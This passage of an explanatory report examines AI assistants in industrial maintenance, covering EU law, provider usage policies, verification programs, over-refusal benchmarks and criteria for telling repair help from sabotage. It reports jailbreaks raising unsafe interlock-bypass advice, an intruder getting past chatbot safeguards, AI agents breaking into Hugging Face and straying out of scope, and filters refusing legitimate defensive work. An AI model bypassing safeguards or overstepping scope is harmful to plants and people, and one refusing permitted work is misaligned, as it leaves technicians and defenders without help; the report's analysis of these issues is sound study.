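This assistant can also draft a change to the controller's program, such as a new alarm for contradictory float readings. An engineer reviews and tests the draft, then loads it, because the assistant's account doesn't have permission to. The utility gets a record of what the assistant proposed and who approved it. The utility could also bar the assistant from proposing changes to the low-level stop, which would be sensible at a small station, where the stop may run in the same controller as everything else.

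Approval helps only if the engineer can spot a mistake. A quick review could easily miss the temporary errors that Chen and colleagues found in AI-written programs. The NCSC recommends dividing responsibilities so that no single person controls every part of a critical function, but a small utility may have only one technician on call. An intruder with that technician's login could ask for a harmful change and then approve it.

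A full review also takes too long during an overflow. The technician would do better to run a pump by hand and leave the program alone until morning, so this assistant would offer little more than the reading assistant did that night.

| Assistant | Risks it largely removes | Risks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| No connection | AI changing the equipment; AI as a route into the plant | Wrong advice; leaked files and passwords; no record of the advice |
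| Reads a copy of the data | Typing errors; AI changing the equipment, if data flows only outwards | Wrong advice; a collection of plant data worth stealing; planted text |
| Proposes changes | AI changing the equipment without review; missing records | Wrong advice; careless approval; stolen logins and insiders |

The reading assistant seems the best choice for this station if the utility can set up and maintain the outward-only link. If it can't, an unconnected chatbot with clear rules is probably safer than a badly configured connection, which could leave the controller as exposed as the controllers attacked in July 2026.

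Wrong advice appears in every row because restricting a connection doesn't make an answer correct. The arrangements differ mainly in what a mistake can do before a person can catch it.

### What is binding?

CISA and its partners say all actions under the joint principles are voluntary. NCSC describes its principles as "goals rather than minimum requirements". A plant must follow IEC 62443 only where a law, regulator or contract requires it. However, companies that run North America's main power grid must meet reliability standards that include cybersecurity, and the EU's NIS2 Directive requires many energy, water and wastewater companies to manage their cyber risks. Neither set of rules deals specifically with AI assistants.

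#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, among other things, for "high-risk" AI systems. These include safety components used to manage and operate critical infrastructure. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard counts six uses in this group, including the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Sewage is not obviously one of them, so a drinking-water pumping station is a clearer example than a sewage pumping station.

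In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component and postponed the requirements. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The law excludes systems that only help users, improve performance or add convenience in ways unrelated to safety, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, determines its intended purpose.

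An AI system that decided when to stop the pumps to prevent damage would probably count as a safety component, while a chatbot that summarises manuals would not. An assistant that tells a technician whether to trust a float is harder to classify, because its maker could call it user assistance, yet a wrong answer could put someone in danger.

The European Commission's draft guidance from May 2026 favours leaving such an assistant out of the high-risk category. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft says that an AI system in critical infrastructure qualifies only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, which excludes functions that merely inform. However, the draft predates the July amendment. The Commission also notes in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) that its guidelines are not binding and that only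 the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The law firm DLA Piper confirms the new start dates of 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which could affect town-owned utilities.

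Since February 2025, organisations that use AI at work, including ordinary assistants, have had to attend to their staff's AI literacy. The July amendment weakened this duty, so organisations must take measures to support AI literacy but do not have to guarantee any level of knowledge. A water utility could meet part of the duty by teaching technicians how these assistants fail and how to check their answers.

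#### The EU Machinery Regulation

Machines such as presses come under the EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, according to AREA (2026), a European association of refrigeration and air-conditioning contractors. In July, the European Union dropped a plan to apply the AI Act's high-risk requirements directly to machinery, because the two laws might overlap. The Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

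For about 18 months after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply, the maker of a press that uses AI to detect a hand near the blade may have no AI-specific requirements to meet. The press must still meet the general health and safety requirements for machinery, as the French workplace-safety body EUROGIP points out.

| Date | What applies in the EU |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Staff AI literacy (weakened in July 2026) |
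| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for AI safety components in critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in other regulated products; latest date for the new AI requirements for machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

### What may a public chatbot tell a stranger?

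The guidance barely addresses this question. The joint principles are written for owners and operators, the connectivity principles for owners, operators, integrators and manufacturers, and the zero trust guide for operators and security staff. The joint principles list BP, Cisco, four companies that sell security products, and Australian infrastructure organisations as contributors, but no developer of a widely used public chatbot.

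A utility can control what its own assistant reads or changes, but not what someone elsewhere asks a public chatbot about the same model of controller. The intruder at Monterrey used commercial models through accounts that the water utility could neither see nor restrict. The joint principles call for operators to demand that their AI vendors disclose signs that a product may give improper advice, but this arrangement doesn't cover a stranger with a chatbot subscription.

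EU law also applies to public chatbots through its rules for general-purpose AI models. Makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which include offensive cyber capabilities under the EU's code of practice. These companies therefore have a reason to test whether their models help with attacks on infrastructure. The rules don't cover whether a chatbot should explain a particular alarm or how it should treat someone who asks how to get past an interlock.

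Lawmakers can write more specific rules. The amendment that changed the definition of a safety component also bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and extends to systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. There is no similar provision for help with industrial sabotage, and one would be much harder to write. The law can define a forbidden image by its content and the lack of consent, but an explanation of a pump's low-level stop may be the same whether a technician or a saboteur asks for it.

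For now, the guidance protects plants mainly by making strangers' knowledge less useful. Someone who learns from a chatbot how a controller works can do little remotely if the controller can't be reached from outside and its key is set to block changes. Small utilities with exposed controllers have much less of this protection, so they depend more on what chatbots tell strangers, which is largely up to the AI companies.

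## How do AI providers restrict this help today?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all prohibit people from using their models to attack infrastructure, but none of them seems to publish a rule about a technician who asks how to get past a safety interlock. In computer security, the companies enforce their restrictions mostly with automatic filters, which also block a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic and OpenAI relax the restrictions for professionals they have verified. A small utility could probably join one of these verification programs, but they cover security work, not repair.

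### What the policies prohibit

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* goes into the most detail about industrial equipment. The current version is dated 12 November 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas (2026). It prohibits facilitating the "destruction or disruption of critical infrastructure" and gives power grids and water treatment facilities as examples. A separate part prohibits bypassing logins or monitoring tools without authorisation, but makes an exception for security work on "systems you own or operate" or with the owner's permission. A utility or a contractor it has authorised may therefore look for weaknesses in the utility's controllers.

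The policy also covers hardware that acts on a model's output without a person approving the action. This includes equipment that can "arm, disarm, trigger, or override" emergency shutoffs and alarms, and industrial processes in which a fault could injure someone. Anyone who connects Claude to such equipment must have a qualified person who can observe and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. Limits on speed, pressure or temperature must come from the equipment itself or from a controller independent of the model. If Claude ran the pumps at the pumping station, the low-level stop would have to work regardless of Claude's commands.

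These requirements resemble the security agencies' voluntary advice, but Anthropic can suspend customers who ignore them. The requirements don't apply when a qualified person reviews the model's plans or code before the equipment runs them, or when the model only monitors.

Separate rules cover advice to people. In eleven areas, including law, medicine and personal finance, a qualified person must review Claude's recommendation before someone relies on it. Repairing or operating machinery is not one of these areas, so a firm that uses Claude to tell a press operator whether a guard can stay open does not need a qualified reviewer. The operator's request might still violate the general ban on illegal activity, depending on local workplace law.

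OpenAI's usage policies, effective 29 October 2025, prohibit destroying or breaking into other people's systems and property. They also prohibit automating high-stakes decisions about critical infrastructure or product safety components without human review. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, dated 17 December 2024, prohibits using its models to disrupt infrastructure or services. It allows exceptions for purposes such as education or science, and where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Both companies may have changed their wording since those dates.

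OpenAI's wording lets owners work on their own equipment, while Google's leaves more to the company's judgement. Under all three policies, whether a request is allowed can depend on who owns the equipment or what the user intends, which a general chatbot can rarely check.

### How the companies enforce them

The first layer of enforcement is training the model to decline some requests. The model can take the whole conversation into account, ask a question, or give only the safe part of an answer. But a determined user can sometimes get past this training, as the intruder at Monterrey did.

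Filters are separate programs, often called classifiers, that check requests and answers. They can block an answer or send the request to a weaker model. In June 2026, Anthropic used them to turn one model into two products. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, the public version, passed flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber safeguards, was available only to vetted defenders and infrastructure operators. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also share one model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

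With this arrangement, a technician whose harmless question triggers the filter can still get an answer, but from a less capable model. Anthropic acknowledged such mistakes when it launched Fable 5, saying that it had deliberately made the filters cautious and that "sometimes benign requests will trigger our classifiers".

The companies also monitor accounts, which can reveal a pattern that no single request shows. Asking what an industrial gateway does is unremarkable, but it is more suspicious when the same account has been used all week to break into servers. Anthropic may warn users it suspects of violations, slow their access, or suspend or close their accounts, but by then they may already have the answer.

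Monitoring also requires the company to keep records. Anthropic requires members of its verification scheme to let it retain their data, unless their organisation has an exemption. A utility that wants fewer interruptions may therefore have to let an outside company store details of its weaknesses, which the security agencies advise against.

### Access for verified users

Under tiered access, a provider gives verified users abilities that it withholds from the general public. OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, uses identity checks and objective criteria to decide who qualifies. It aims to serve legitimate users "of all sizes", including those who protect critical infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI still prohibits verified users from stealing data, creating malware, or running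 destructive or unauthorised tests.

OpenAI also builds special models for these users. It first offered one, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in a limited preview to people who defend critical infrastructure (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*). Its successor, introduced on 5 November 2026 in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, finds exploitable weaknesses and develops fixes. OpenAI trained it to stay within the scope that researchers set, which could reduce the out-of-scope attempts that Yu and colleagues saw in their trial. At first, only a small number of approved customers could use the model (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*).

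OpenAI announced the next version, GPT-6.2 Cyber, less than a month later. The Chinese news site Ifeng reports in *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2 Cyber网络安全模型，联合AWS提供最高2500万美元云服务抵扣* (2026) that eligible customers can use it early, but that OpenAI has not set a date or price for general release.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a scheme with three tiers. All three prohibit physical damage, extortion, mass destruction of data or devices, and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

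| Tier | What it allows | Small utility | Maintenance contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to intrusions, analysing malware, checking weaknesses | Probably eligible | Probably eligible for its own systems; needs a second approval to work for clients |
| Red Team Access | Authorised practice attacks | Only with its own testing team | Only if it is also a qualified testing firm |
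| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

The last two columns are estimates based on the published criteria. Anthropic says that Defense Access suits most infrastructure operators and that running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for the highest tier. It reviews every application for that tier together with the US government.

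### Can a small utility or a contractor qualify?

A small utility can manage the paperwork for Defense Access. It needs a paid account, its business registration details, and a description of its security work. It must also confirm that staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys (the codes that connect software to the model) at least every seven days. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. From 15 December 2026, it will require a login method that resists phishing and will no longer accept long-lived keys.

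These rules make sense, because an intruder who took over a verified account would get its privileges. But the utilities that most need help have the hardest time meeting them. A town that left its controller exposed to the internet with a default password may have nobody who knows what phishing-resistant login is.

A contractor that wants to use Claude for clients' security must register that service separately, because approval covers only security work on a company's own systems. The client may receive only finished work that the contractor's staff have reviewed. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications in about a week and may expel members who serve clients without approval. These rules are a reasonable way to stop a company from reselling its access, but a week is too long for a contractor who suspects in the middle of a repair that someone has altered a pump's program.

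That contractor could still do a lot with an ordinary account. Anthropic lets everyone use its public models to review code, fix known problems and sort security alerts, though the filters may interrupt malware analysis. A technician who only wants to know why a float has stopped the pumps isn't doing security work, so they shouldn't need verification.

However, joining the scheme may not help if Claude refuses to discuss an interlock, because the scheme changes only the cyber filters. No AI company seems to run a scheme for maintenance staff like the registries that vet locksmiths and garages.

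#### Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic announced a programme to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The programme combines Claude models, Anthropic's engineers and its threat research with the expertise of outside companies (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*). The partners include Dragos, Nozomi Networks and Rockwell Automation.

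Anthropic is starting with "a small cohort of providers" to learn what works. Most small utilities will therefore have to wait, and may benefit mainly through a supplier such as Rockwell. This could suit them better than applying for direct access, because a supplier that finds a weakness in a common controller can warn all its customers. Anthropic acknowledges that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

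Small public bodies can also apply for financial support. StateScoop reports that Anthropic has set aside up to $15 million in credits for state, local, tribal and territorial governments, with up to $100,000 for each of the smaller ones. If each recipient got $100,000, the credits would reach only 150 of them. In September, OpenAI announced in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* that it was committing $1 billion to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships for essential services in the United States and abroad.

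Training and technical support may help a small utility more than credits would. Credits pay for a model that can list a plant's weaknesses, but someone still has to go to the site and fix them.

### How well do the restrictions tell safe requests from risky ones?

The best evidence comes from computer security. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 430 tasks, each based on a known software weakness. They ran each task's three phases separately: finding and explaining a weakness, writing a minimal demonstration of one, and turning one into a working attack.

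Saebo and colleagues counted all the explanations as safe and all the working attacks as risky. The demonstrations were harder to classify, because some only show that a flaw exists while others are nearly attacks. Three security experts graded each demonstration from 1 to 4, with higher grades for those that would take less work to turn into an attack. The researchers treated grades 1 and 2 as safe. Any two experts' grades fell on the same side of that line 82% of the time.

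Five of the seven commercial models refused every risky request, but they also refused many safe ones, from 28% for GPT-6 Astra to 62% for Claude Opus 5.5. None of the five would write a demonstration, however harmless.

GPT-6 Astra answered 72% of the safe requests, close to the 73% that a model would answer if it simply explained every weakness and refused everything else. It therefore seems to have sorted requests by type and not by how dangerous the answer would be. Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than that on demonstrations, refusing 93% of the safer ones but only 76% of the more dangerous ones.

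Of 5,614 refusals by the commercial models, 99.5% came from a filter or a switch to a weaker model, and only 28 came from the model itself. Better judgement in the model would therefore have made little difference, because the filter usually acted first. In 12 cases, however, the older models Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra had already produced something that worked before the refusal.

Saebo and colleagues also tested five models on 50 of the tasks with an added explanation of who was asking, such as a student, a company's security team or a hired tester. Three models hardly changed their behaviour. Opus 5.5 became less helpful, answering 37% to 51% of the safe requests, compared with 53% when the user gave no explanation. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer of the risky requests. An assistant that asks technicians about their job would therefore need to stay helpful when they answer honestly, without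 relaxing its safeguards because of an explanation it hasn't verified.

#### What over-refusal can cost

Refusals can hurt people under attack. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Saebo and colleagues, commercial AI agents refused to help Hugging Face with critical defensive work, so the company ran open-weight models itself, which anyone can download. A small water utility would rarely have the staff or computers to do the same.

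Each unnecessary refusal also deprives users of more useful work as models improve, because a better model is more likely to have succeeded at the task. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 78% of the safe requests it accepted, compared with 60% for Opus 4.8.

These figures are only a rough guide to how often filters block maintenance questions. The tasks involve software flaws rather than equipment faults, and a question about a pump seldom looks like a request for attack code. Filters probably block repair questions much less often, but there appear to be no published figures. The results also cover only ordinary accounts, not members of the verification schemes, although Anthropic warns that even approved users may sometimes be blocked by mistake.

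### Do models give unsafe industrial advice?

A second benchmark, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), deals more directly with industrial work. It includes questions about several industries. The part on industry and critical infrastructure tests for unsafe control settings, advice that bypasses safety interlocks and alarms, and help that makes disruptions more likely. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer was unsafe.

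Tong and colleagues report results for 18 models, 12 of which gave no unsafe answers in this part when asked directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rate of unsafe answers, at 20%, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale at 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 13%. They then added jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safeguards. With these, the rates ranged from zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 37% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

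Sonnet 4.5's rate fell to 2% with the jailbreaks. The obvious manipulation may have made the model more cautious, while a plain question about an interlock looked routine. If so, its safeguards detected attackers more reliably than they detected dangerous requests from people who meant no harm. Since most such requests probably come from workers in a hurry, this weakness could matter more than resistance to jailbreaks.

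The result has limits, though. The percentages suggest about 30 direct questions per industry, so 20% would be only six unsafe answers. GPT-4o is an old model and may have misjudged some of them. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The published rates also combine interlock bypasses with other unsafe advice.

The benchmark doesn't measure over-refusal either. A model that refused every question about interlocks, including why one had tripped, would get a perfect score. CyberDualEval measures both over-refusal and harmful compliance, but it doesn't cover industrial safety. A test that measured both there would be more useful to plants, but nobody seems to have published one.

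### Do open-weight models make restrictions pointless?

Restrictions on commercial models can't stop someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. The model can run without the developer's filters, and the developer can't monitor the conversation or close the account. The three open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested refused almost nothing, and they completed 59% to 64% of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check. If attackers can use these models freely, restrictions on Claude and GPT may mainly inconvenience honest people.

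A developer can try to make an open model less dangerous before releasing it. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the previous model's 33%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Much of the remaining skill probably comes from general programming ability, which a developer can't remove without making the product much less useful. But Moonshot's approach doesn't depend on filters that a user can leave out.

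Open models are also somewhat behind commercial ones. Sebastian Raschka estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that in early December Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public commercial models. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). These comparisons use public commercial models, so the gap to restricted models such as Mythos may be larger.

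#### What a delay is worth

A delay of several months lets defenders use a new ability first. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the company gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations in April 2026 and widened access to its successor in August. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) says some of the organisations in this programme reported at least 129,000 verified software weaknesses between April and July. That figure comes from the company that sells the model, and it doesn't show how many weaknesses were fixed. But even if the organisations fixed only a fraction, attackers with later open models would have fewer to use.

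Industrial plants benefit less from such a delay than software companies do, because six months may pass before a plant installs a single update.

Inconvenience can also stop some attackers. Running a large open model means buying expensive computers, or at least renting them and setting everything up. The intruder at Monterrey used commercial models although open ones were available, gave up on the gateway once the passwords failed, and might have given up sooner if Claude had refused to help. A refusal would not stop a well-prepared state-backed group. Using commercial models also leaves records for investigators.

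The case for restrictions therefore depends on what they withhold. Restricting abilities that only the newest models have gives defenders several months to fix weaknesses. Refusing to explain a fault code slows the technician and gives defenders almost no extra time, because an attacker can look the code up in the manual or ask an open model. Several months is enough time for a utility to disconnect an old controller from the internet, which takes a day if it knows the connection exists, but replacing the controller may take years.

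## How could an assistant separate maintenance help from attack help?

Explaining a fault code gives an attacker little that a manual would not, but writing a program that changes controllers at forty sites could help an attacker a great deal. An assistant that can tell these requests apart does not have to refuse a whole subject. The best signs seem to be whether the answer would let someone change a machine or only read data from it, remove a protection or restore it, and reach one site or many. The subject of the request and the user's stated reason are much weaker signs.

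Researchers have published proposals for sorting computer security requests, but there appears to be no published proposal for sorting requests about repairing industrial equipment. The assessment of nine criteria, the sample requests and the emergency below are therefore a synthesis of the evidence, and nobody has tested them.

### Two proposals from computer security

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a request by its technical content. Experts rate how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm that attack could do, how much expertise the answer contains, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests. Each AI company then decides how to combine the ratings. The raters ignore the user's stated purpose because anyone can invent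 one. In one comparison, three leading models refused one request but complied with another that asked for the same actions after a different introduction.

The ratings depend on judgement. For example, experts disagreed about how common a request was because they had worked in different organisations. The framework also rates each request separately, which makes it easier to evade by splitting a task into pieces.

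Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, sort requests by target instead. They propose that agents always refuse to attack systems in government, healthcare, the power grid and transport, always help with obvious practice targets, and decide everything else by context. They also want agents to inspect the target before deciding. Models rarely did this in their tests, and an agent checked the target and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs. The models tested are now old, but the results show that a written rule is of little use if the agent doesn't check the facts the rule depends on.

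A fixed list of forbidden targets is simple and may suit requests to break into a system. It would work badly for repair requests, because the assistant would refuse to help an electrician at a substation as well as a saboteur.

### Nine possible criteria

Refusing every request about interlocks or controllers stops careless attackers, but it also stops nearly everyone who repairs the equipment. An attacker can often get around the refusal by rewording the request. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from student teams defending computer networks in a US competition. The models refused 30.5% of the requests that contained security-sensitive words and 11.2% of the others. One of the sensitive words was "bypass", which technicians use every week. The models date from 2024, so the gap could be smaller today, and the requests with sensitive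 words may also have been riskier in other ways.

Judging requests by their stated purpose catches people who admit that they want to cause harm, but misses anyone willing to lie. Explaining their purpose may even make honest users more likely to be refused. Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed the mention from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%. An assistant should take an admission of harmful intent seriously, but an innocent explanation should not persuade it to give help it would otherwise refuse. It can still ask what job the technician is doing, because the answer often improves the diagnosis.

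An assistant could help users read data from equipment but refuse to help them write to it. This rule stops direct changes to equipment, including well-meant mistakes, but not reconnaissance, such as the disguised monitoring scripts aimed at Siemens controllers. The rule is fairly hard to evade when the assistant writes the program itself, because it can see whether the program sends commands. In conversation, a user can easily evade it by asking what a value means and then changing it with other software.

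**Restoring or defeating protection.** Of the nine criteria, this one deals most directly with both unsafe shortcuts and sabotage. It should also cover requests to silence an alarm or falsify a reading. It misses attacks that leave the protections alone, such as the one that cut power in Ukraine in 2015, and it can wrongly block an authorised test. A user can get around it by claiming that a working sensor is broken, but if the assistant explains how to check and replace the sensor, the user gains very little from the lie.

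An assistant could consider **whether a request concerns one machine or many**. Repairs usually concern one, while attack campaigns like that of July 2026 depend on reaching many. This criterion misses an attack on a single important plant, as in the TRITON case, and inconveniences a utility that runs forty pumping stations. A user who wants an explanation can easily get around it by asking about one controller, because the answer applies to every other controller of that type. The criterion works better when the user asks for a program, especially one that searches for machines by itself.

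**Authority over the equipment** would be the most valuable criterion if an assistant could check it. It would stop outsiders, though not a disgruntled employee or someone with a stolen login. Anyone can type "I work here", and Jones and colleagues conclude that AI agents "cannot reliably verify legitimate authorization". A work order in the plant's own system or a key that somebody has to turn at the machine is harder to fake, but a general chatbot can't check either.

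**Level of detail.** The more complete an answer is, the less work it leaves an attacker. Saebo and colleagues tested this by giving two models demonstrations of software weaknesses and asking for working attacks. The most advanced grade of demonstration raised one model's successes from 15 of 27 to 26 of 27, while the grade below raised them only from 14 of 24 to 17 of 24. Judging requests by detail misses cases where an insider needs only a general explanation. Users can't disguise how detailed an answer is, but they can collect the detail over several questions. Technicians also need detail, and exact steps for replacing a float are harmless.

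A **reversibility** test identifies changes that nobody can undo, such as the one that destroyed Forescout's controller. It can miss a change that floods a street, because the setting itself takes only a second to restore. A user can also make a permanent change sound temporary, and an assistant that doesn't know the equipment can't tell.

An assistant could take more care when the worst consequence of misuse is more serious. For example, a question about a valve deserves more care at a chlorine store than in a greenhouse. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) applies this approach to extreme cases by ruling out any use of OpenAI's models to facilitate "critical and high severity harms". But almost any large machine can kill someone, so an assistant that judged every question by its worst possible outcome would refuse most of them. Users can also hide the consequences by calling a chemical plant a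 school project.

These criteria work best if the assistant first considers what its answer would do. If the answer only explains or restores something, the assistant can usually help without asking who the user is, so most technicians would never have to prove their authority. If the answer would change live equipment, defeat a protection or reach many sites, the assistant should look for better evidence that the user is authorized, and more of it where the consequences would be worse.

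### Why refusing by topic stops so many technicians

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000,000 requests about equipment, of which 100 are malicious. A filter stops 90% of the malicious requests and 1% of the legitimate ones. A second check of the stopped requests clears 95% of the legitimate ones and 10% of the malicious ones.

| | Malicious | Legitimate | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
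| Stopped by the filter | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Still blocked after the second check | 81 | About 500 | 14% |

The filter stops 111 legitimate requests for every malicious one, even though it sounds accurate. The second check reduces that to about six but lets nine more malicious requests through, so 19 of the 100 malicious requests get through in total.

The numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have published the real share of malicious requests. If that share were ten times lower than assumed, the filter would stop about 1,100 legitimate requests for each malicious one. Even a very good filter can't entirely remove this problem, because attackers are rare.

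Refusing by topic is much worse than using this filter. If a fifth of legitimate requests mentioned controllers or interlocks, banning those subjects would block about 200,000 legitimate requests to catch at most 100 malicious ones.

The second check helps only if it is harder for attackers to pass than for technicians. If it just asked users why they wanted to know, and attackers passed as easily as everyone else, only four or five of the 90 malicious requests would stay blocked. A check of what the answer would do is harder to pass by lying. It also doesn't have to end in a refusal, because the assistant can give the safe part of the answer.

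The calculation doesn't account for honest requests that are unsafe to answer. It counts a tired worker who wants to defeat a machine's safety guard as legitimate, but the worker could lose a hand if the assistant clears the request and answers it literally. The calculation also weights all mistakes equally, although one successful attack on a chemical plant could do more harm than thousands of unnecessary refusals. That difference in harm is a reason to be strict about a few dangerous answers, but a poor reason to be strict about the whole subject.

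### Four requests

#### A drive fault code

If a technician asks what a fault code means on a drive, the unit that controls a motor's speed, the assistant should answer fully. It can explain the code, list the likely causes starting with the easiest to check, and warn that a drive may hold a dangerous charge after the power is off. It should ask whether the fault appears at start-up or under load, and ask for the exact model, since the same code can mean different things on different products.

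The assistant has no reason to ask for proof of employment. It should refer the technician to the manufacturer's manual for the safe waiting time before opening the unit. If the fault returns after each reset, a supervisor should decide whether to keep running the motor, because repeated resets can hide a worsening problem.

#### A guard switch that keeps tripping

If a press operator says that the guard switch keeps stopping the machine and asks how to bypass it, the assistant should help find the cause of the stops without explaining the bypass. The guard may not be closing fully, or dirt, vibration or a damaged cable may be triggering the switch. A qualified person can check these with the press locked out.

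The assistant would learn most by asking whether the press stops even when the guard is properly shut, and whether anyone needs to reach inside while it runs. If someone does, the switch may be working correctly and the job may need the special operating mode that some manufacturers provide. The assistant should refer the operator to the manufacturer for that mode and to a supervisor for any bypass, which needs a permit, and say plainly that the press should stay off until then. This answer is appropriate for both an honest operator and a saboteur, so the assistant doesn't have to decide which one is asking.

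#### A program to query controllers at many sites

Someone asks for a program that collects readings from controllers at forty pumping stations. This request is the hardest of the four to judge, because utilities need such programs but the attackers described in the August advisory disguised their scripts as monitoring tools.

The assistant can ask who operates the stations, which readings are needed and whether a central system already collects them. Many utilities have such a system, and a program could make the needed reports from its stored data without contacting any controller. The assistant can write that program for anyone. If no central system exists, it can help draft a specification for the equipment supplier and recommend a trial at one station.

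A general chatbot should refuse to write a program that searches for controllers, tries to log in to them or changes anything. An attacker could use those functions on other people's equipment, and a utility that knows its own sites doesn't need most of them. An assistant inside the vendor's software could do more, because it could restrict the program to the controllers in the customer's project. Whichever assistant is used, the manager responsible for the utility's control network should approve the program. These limits will slow down a small utility that has no central system, and the chatbot will sometimes refuse when it should have helped.

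#### A lost car key

Suppose a driver has lost the only key to a car and asks how to make a new one work. The assistant should explain that a dealer or a suitably registered locksmith can supply and register a replacement, and that the driver should bring identification and proof of ownership. It can check that there is no spare, and ask whether the driver has breakdown cover and whether the key may have been stolen. If it may have been, the driver should also ask for the old key to be cancelled and tell the insurer.

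The assistant should withhold key codes and ways around the immobiliser, even from a driver who uploads convincing ownership papers. NASTF and SERMI already have people check ownership, and a chatbot can't compare the papers with the car. An honest driver loses little, because replacing a key usually requires special equipment anyway. If a child is locked inside, the assistant should first advise calling the emergency services.

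### When a refusal is dangerous

At the pumping station, the water has nearly reached the hatch and both pumps are off. The technician asks how to make the controller ignore the low-low float, and says they will otherwise climb into the well and free it. An assistant that refused to discuss disabling a safety device would leave the technician with the plan to climb in, which could be fatal because sewage can give off toxic gas. A colleague who goes in to help can collapse too.

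The assistant should first tell the technician not to enter the well and to call for help. It should also ask whether anyone is already in the well, because starting a pump could injure them. It can then explain why the float signals contradict each other and suggest running a pump by hand, if the site's procedure allows it, with somebody watching the water from outside. The technician should phone the person in charge of the site, who decides whether to override a protection. The assistant doesn't need to supply a change to the controller's program to give this help.

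An attacker could invent an emergency to pressure the assistant. But advice to keep people away, follow the site's procedure and phone the supervisor is almost useless for sabotage, so the assistant can give it at once without checking the story. It should be more suspicious if the only fix for the supposed emergency is a remote change to somebody else's equipment.

There is no well-documented case of a refusal causing physical harm at a plant. The nearest evidence is the refusals Hugging Face met during the July 2026 intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, including real attack commands, and that the filters could not distinguish the investigators from the attacker. The company turned to an open-weight model and did in hours what would usually take days.

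Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads" during an active incident. His company hosts open models and benefits when people prefer them, but its account of the refusals is specific. Hugging Face says the experience is not an argument against safeguards, and advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one. A small utility could at least keep its manuals, emergency procedure and supplier's phone number where staff can reach them without a chatbot.

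### Agents that can change equipment

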